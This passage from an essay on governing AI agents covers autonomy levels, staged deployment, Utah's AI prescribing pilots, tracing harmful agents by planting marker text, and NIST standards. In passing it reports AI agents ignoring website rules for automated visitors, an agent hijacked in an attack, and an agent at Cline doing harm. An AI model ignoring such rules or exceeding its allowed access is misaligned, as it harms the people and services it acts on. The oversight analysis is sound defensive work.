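Some researchers would set a limit on agents themselves. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths in the program, selects tools, and decides whether to take another step. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code without limits set in advance.

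Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. A user who hands over more control has fewer chances to catch a mistake, and an agent that can reach more systems can do more damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes it over. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people found the error by comparing several warning systems. The paper recommends agents that do part of the work while people keep control.

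If the law forbids a whole category of agents, nobody has to estimate how dangerous a particular one is, and companies that obey don't lose customers to competitors in the same country that offer more autonomy. A prohibition would also prevent access from widening through small steps that each look reasonable.

The boundary is harder to draw in practice. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so which side they fall on depends on whether the limits around them actually restrict what they do. An agent can also do great harm with little autonomy. A ban on full autonomy would not have covered the agent at Cline, whose only job was to sort issue reports. Limits on autonomy and limits on access protect against different failures, and a company may need both.

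A better-known proposal would restrict models instead of agents. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter, signed by more than 50,000 people, that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A signatory could still want banks to build payment systems for today's agents.

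### What people lose by waiting

Delay also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a failure. In Utah, most counties have an official shortage of mental health providers, and up to 500,000 residents lack adequate care, according to state figures in PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of a medicine that was working. Legion Health's AI is allowed to renew existing psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients.

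How much delay hurts people depends on what they can do instead. A traveller who can't send an agent to book a flight loses a few minutes, whereas a patient with no psychiatrist nearby may have no good alternative. But a wrong prescription can also do more harm than a mistake in a flight booking. Both facts favour deciding separately for each use when to build agent infrastructure, rather than setting a single start date for all of it.

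### How staged building works

Staged building means widening agents' access step by step, taking each step only after testing the safeguards it depends on. For example, a bank that wants to let agents pay customers' bills would first build systems that identify each agent, record what it does, cap its spending and reverse mistaken payments. Staff would then use dummy accounts to try to defeat these systems before any agent could spend real money. That way, when an agent makes its first real mistake, the bank can trace and undo it.

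Next, the bank runs a trial with 200 volunteers and a $50 limit on each payment. If every agent makes one bad $50 payment, the loss is $10,000, which the bank can refund. The trial should include some difficult customers and paid attackers, because the bank would learn very little from 200 cooperative volunteers with simple bills.

Each permission expires after 90 days unless someone renews it. Credentials from abandoned projects stop working without anyone having to revoke them, and agents have less time to improve between reviews.

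A permission also specifies the model it covers. If the customer's agent switches models, the permission stops working until the bank has checked the new model. Without this rule, a stronger model could have up to 90 days of access that the bank had approved for the previous one.

Finally, the bank writes down in advance what would make it widen or narrow access. It might raise the limit to $200 after 10,000 payments if it can trace every error and the attackers have failed to get past the cap. It might return to human approval after a single theft. The bank can decide on widening access at a meeting, but narrowing should be automatic, because a manager deciding during an incident will also be thinking about the customers waiting for their bills to be paid.

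### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began an example of staged building in October 2026, when it authorised Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains that the system is limited to adults and to topical treatments such as creams. It analyses photographs of the face and structured medical information, then chooses only from treatments approved in advance.

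A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. The table uses a 95 percent confidence limit to show how much a perfect record would establish at each point.

| Stage | Physician's review | Serious-error rate that a perfect record could still hide |
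|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Before each prescription goes out | Up to about 3 percent |
| Up to the 500th patient | Daily, after the AI has issued it | Up to about 0.6 percent |
| Later patients | A weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

These uncertainties are probably acceptable for acne creams, but the same counts would not be enough for a drug that can kill, because a hidden error rate of 0.6 percent would be far too high.

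The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's general description of such pilots, *Frequently Asked Questions*, is stricter in places. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. A pilot can move to weekly reviews only if physicians agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's decisions over hundreds of cases and the AI has never missed a "hard stop", a rule that blocks a patient or passes the case to a person. Pregnancy triggers one such rule. In the last stage, auditors check at least 10 percent of cases each month.

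The number of cases matters as much as the 95 percent threshold. An AI that physicians would agree with 93 percent of the time in the long run would still have about a 29 percent chance of passing after 100 independent cases, and about a 4 percent chance after 500. Nolla says that clinicians already agreed with more than 96 percent of its recommendations, but agreement does not establish safety, because a physician who reads the AI's answer first may accept a poor choice that they would not have made alone.

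The AI's access can also shrink. A company must report a severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours. The AI then stops prescribing independently, and every case returns to human review. The office can end an agreement at any time, and an initial agreement lasts at most 12 months. Patients can still sue, and companies must have insurance that covers harm from AI or set aside their own money before enrolling anyone.

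Some people think Utah has not been careful enough. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026 about an earlier pilot by the company Doctronic. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for common chronic conditions. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot also raises questions about federal law, which a state cannot waive. For example, the system might be a medical device that needs federal approval.

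### Whether a new model should restart the count

If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, most of the evidence would be about a model no longer in use. The new model might read photographs differently or miss a hard stop that the old one caught. Continuing with weekly samples would mean trusting the new model because of the old one's record.

Utah's rules could prevent this. Each agreement covers one named company and "one described product". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to follow its approved proposal and the office's director to approve any amendment in writing. If the proposal names the model version, the company has to get approval before changing models, but it may not have to if the proposal refers only to "our AI system".

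Doctronic could originally move to the next phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Under the revised agreement, the state requires 250 for each group of medicines, because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence of success with another. By the same reasoning, success with one model is weak evidence of success with another model.

A complete restart would take a long time, however. If it took Nolla three months to reach 500 patients and the company changed models every four months, the AI would spend nine months of the year in the first two stages. Nolla might then keep an old model to avoid the paperwork, even if the new one made fewer mistakes.

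A partial restart would be more practical. Nolla could run the new model on the 500 earlier cases, and physicians would examine only the answers that differed from the ones they had accepted. If 6 percent differed, they would review 30 cases. The new model would then treat a smaller group of patients, perhaps 50, under full review before returning to the later stages. If it missed a hard stop in either test, the count would go back to zero.

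This shortcut is reasonable for Nolla because its AI can choose only from a short list, so a more capable model gains no new powers. If an agent has a bank account and an email address, however, a stronger model could use them in ways its predecessor never attempted. Old cases would contain no examples of those actions, so the trial should restart in full when the model changes and include new attacks on the safeguards.

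### How far protective infrastructure has come

Staged building assumes that the protective systems exist. Bengio and colleagues, whose report had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, found the strongest agreement on attribution, where developers increasingly give agents their own identity credentials. They describe infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as "less mature". Most monitoring tools work within one company's system, although standards for recording agents' activity are beginning to appear.

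This order is awkward for anyone who wants protection first. A bank can increasingly ask an agent to identify itself, but it has few shared tools for detecting or undoing harm the agent does across several companies. Some popular agents also ignore existing rules, such as the website files that list what automated visitors should leave alone.

Even attribution works mainly for agents that cooperate. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim et al., 2026) points out that the victim of a harmful agent sees its actions but not the account behind it, while the company that hosts the agent's model has the account records but doesn't know which of many sessions caused the harm. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack by itself, but learned that OpenAI's models were responsible only after the two companies connected their separate investigations.

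Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two sets of records. An authorised investigator puts an unusual piece of text, such as a made-up reference number, where the agent will read it. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's host searches its logs for it within a short time window. The search finds the account almost every time if nobody is trying to hide. If someone rewrites incoming text, the investigator can instead use a distinctive combination of topic and tone that the agent needs for its task.

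The method requires the host's cooperation, and it can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their own computers. As open-weight models improve, the method will miss a growing number of dangerous agents. A bank can still require identification before it opens an account, which is another reason to focus on access that an institution has to approve.

### What NIST has done so far

Shared safeguards also need shared standards. NIST began the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to provide them. The agency plans to support industry-led standards, help communities develop open-source protocols, and advance research on agents' security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

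Its first steps were mostly to gather information. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists a request for comments on securing agents, due 9 March; a call for submissions on barriers to adoption, due 20 March; and a concept paper on identity, with comments due 2 April. In July, Bengio and colleagues still listed developing and standardising agent protocols among the key challenges.

Consultation is useful because companies are unlikely to adopt a standard that ignores how their systems work. But a company that connected its agents to payments in the spring had to choose its safeguards before any of this work was finished. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* also presents secure agents as a way to achieve wide adoption and American dominance in the technology, and a standard written for those aims may make agents easier to connect before it makes them easier to stop.

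NIST has no power to make private companies follow its standards. Pillsbury expects the standards to influence procurement requirements and financial supervision, which could pressure companies to follow them. For example, a bank will take an examiner's request for a tested way to suspend agents more seriously than a voluntary guideline.

### Who would enforce each stage

Each part of staged building can formally remain in place after it has stopped protecting anyone. For each part, the table lists who could enforce it, what they could measure, and how a company under commercial pressure might get around it.

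| Stage | Who could enforce it | What to measure | How pressure could empty it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective systems first | The company that grants access, and its regulator | Share of actions traced to an account; time taken to stop an agent; share of test losses reversed | Buying the software but never running a drill |
| Restricted trial | A regulator that permits the trial | Errors per task; successful attacks; agreement with experts | Choosing easy cases, or announcing the launch before the results |
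| Expiring permissions | The service that issues access tokens | Share renewed after a real review; credentials left from finished projects | Renewing everything automatically |
| New authorisation for a new model | The company that grants access, using notices from the model's vendor | Results on old cases and under new attacks | Calling a new model a minor update |
| Conditions for widening or withdrawing access | A regulator or outside auditor | Results against limits set in advance; time from a breach to withdrawal | Loosening the limits after missing them |

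In Utah, state agencies enforce most of these stages. The AI office and the agency that licenses the profession must both approve a pilot, companies report every month, and the state publishes the agreements so outsiders can compare the promises with the results. But most agents don't need a state's permission to begin work. When a company connects an agent to its own email, the managers who want the savings usually also decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

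Financial pressure can distort even a supervised trial. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. At that price, the first 100 patients bring in about $500 a month, which would pay for very little of a physician's time. The company therefore has a strong reason to leave the first stage quickly. Utah can resist this pressure as long as it bases the timing of the next stage on evidence, not the company's budget.

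Voluntary conditions are weaker still. Sanders's letter cites OpenAI's 2025 promise that if its models reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt development until strong safeguards were in place. In August 2026, as Mowshowitz describes, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached that level and locked the model down, while Altman made clear that he still hoped to release it soon. OpenAI released it within weeks. The company may well have added the promised safeguards, but it had written the condition itself, judged whether it was met, and stood to earn revenue from the release.

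Outside auditors could remove part of this conflict. Alex Bores, a New York Assembly member, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts, even as its leaders called for restraint. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards no government yet required, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. An audit does little good if the company can choose a lenient auditor, so it would be better for a regulator to assign the auditor.

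Insurers have a different incentive, because they lose money when a safeguard fails. An insurer that has to pay for harm done by Nolla's AI has good reason to ask which model is running and when someone last tested the hard stops. It could raise the premium after an untested upgrade or refuse coverage. But to set a sensible premium, it would need records of how often such systems fail, and nobody has collected them for most agents.
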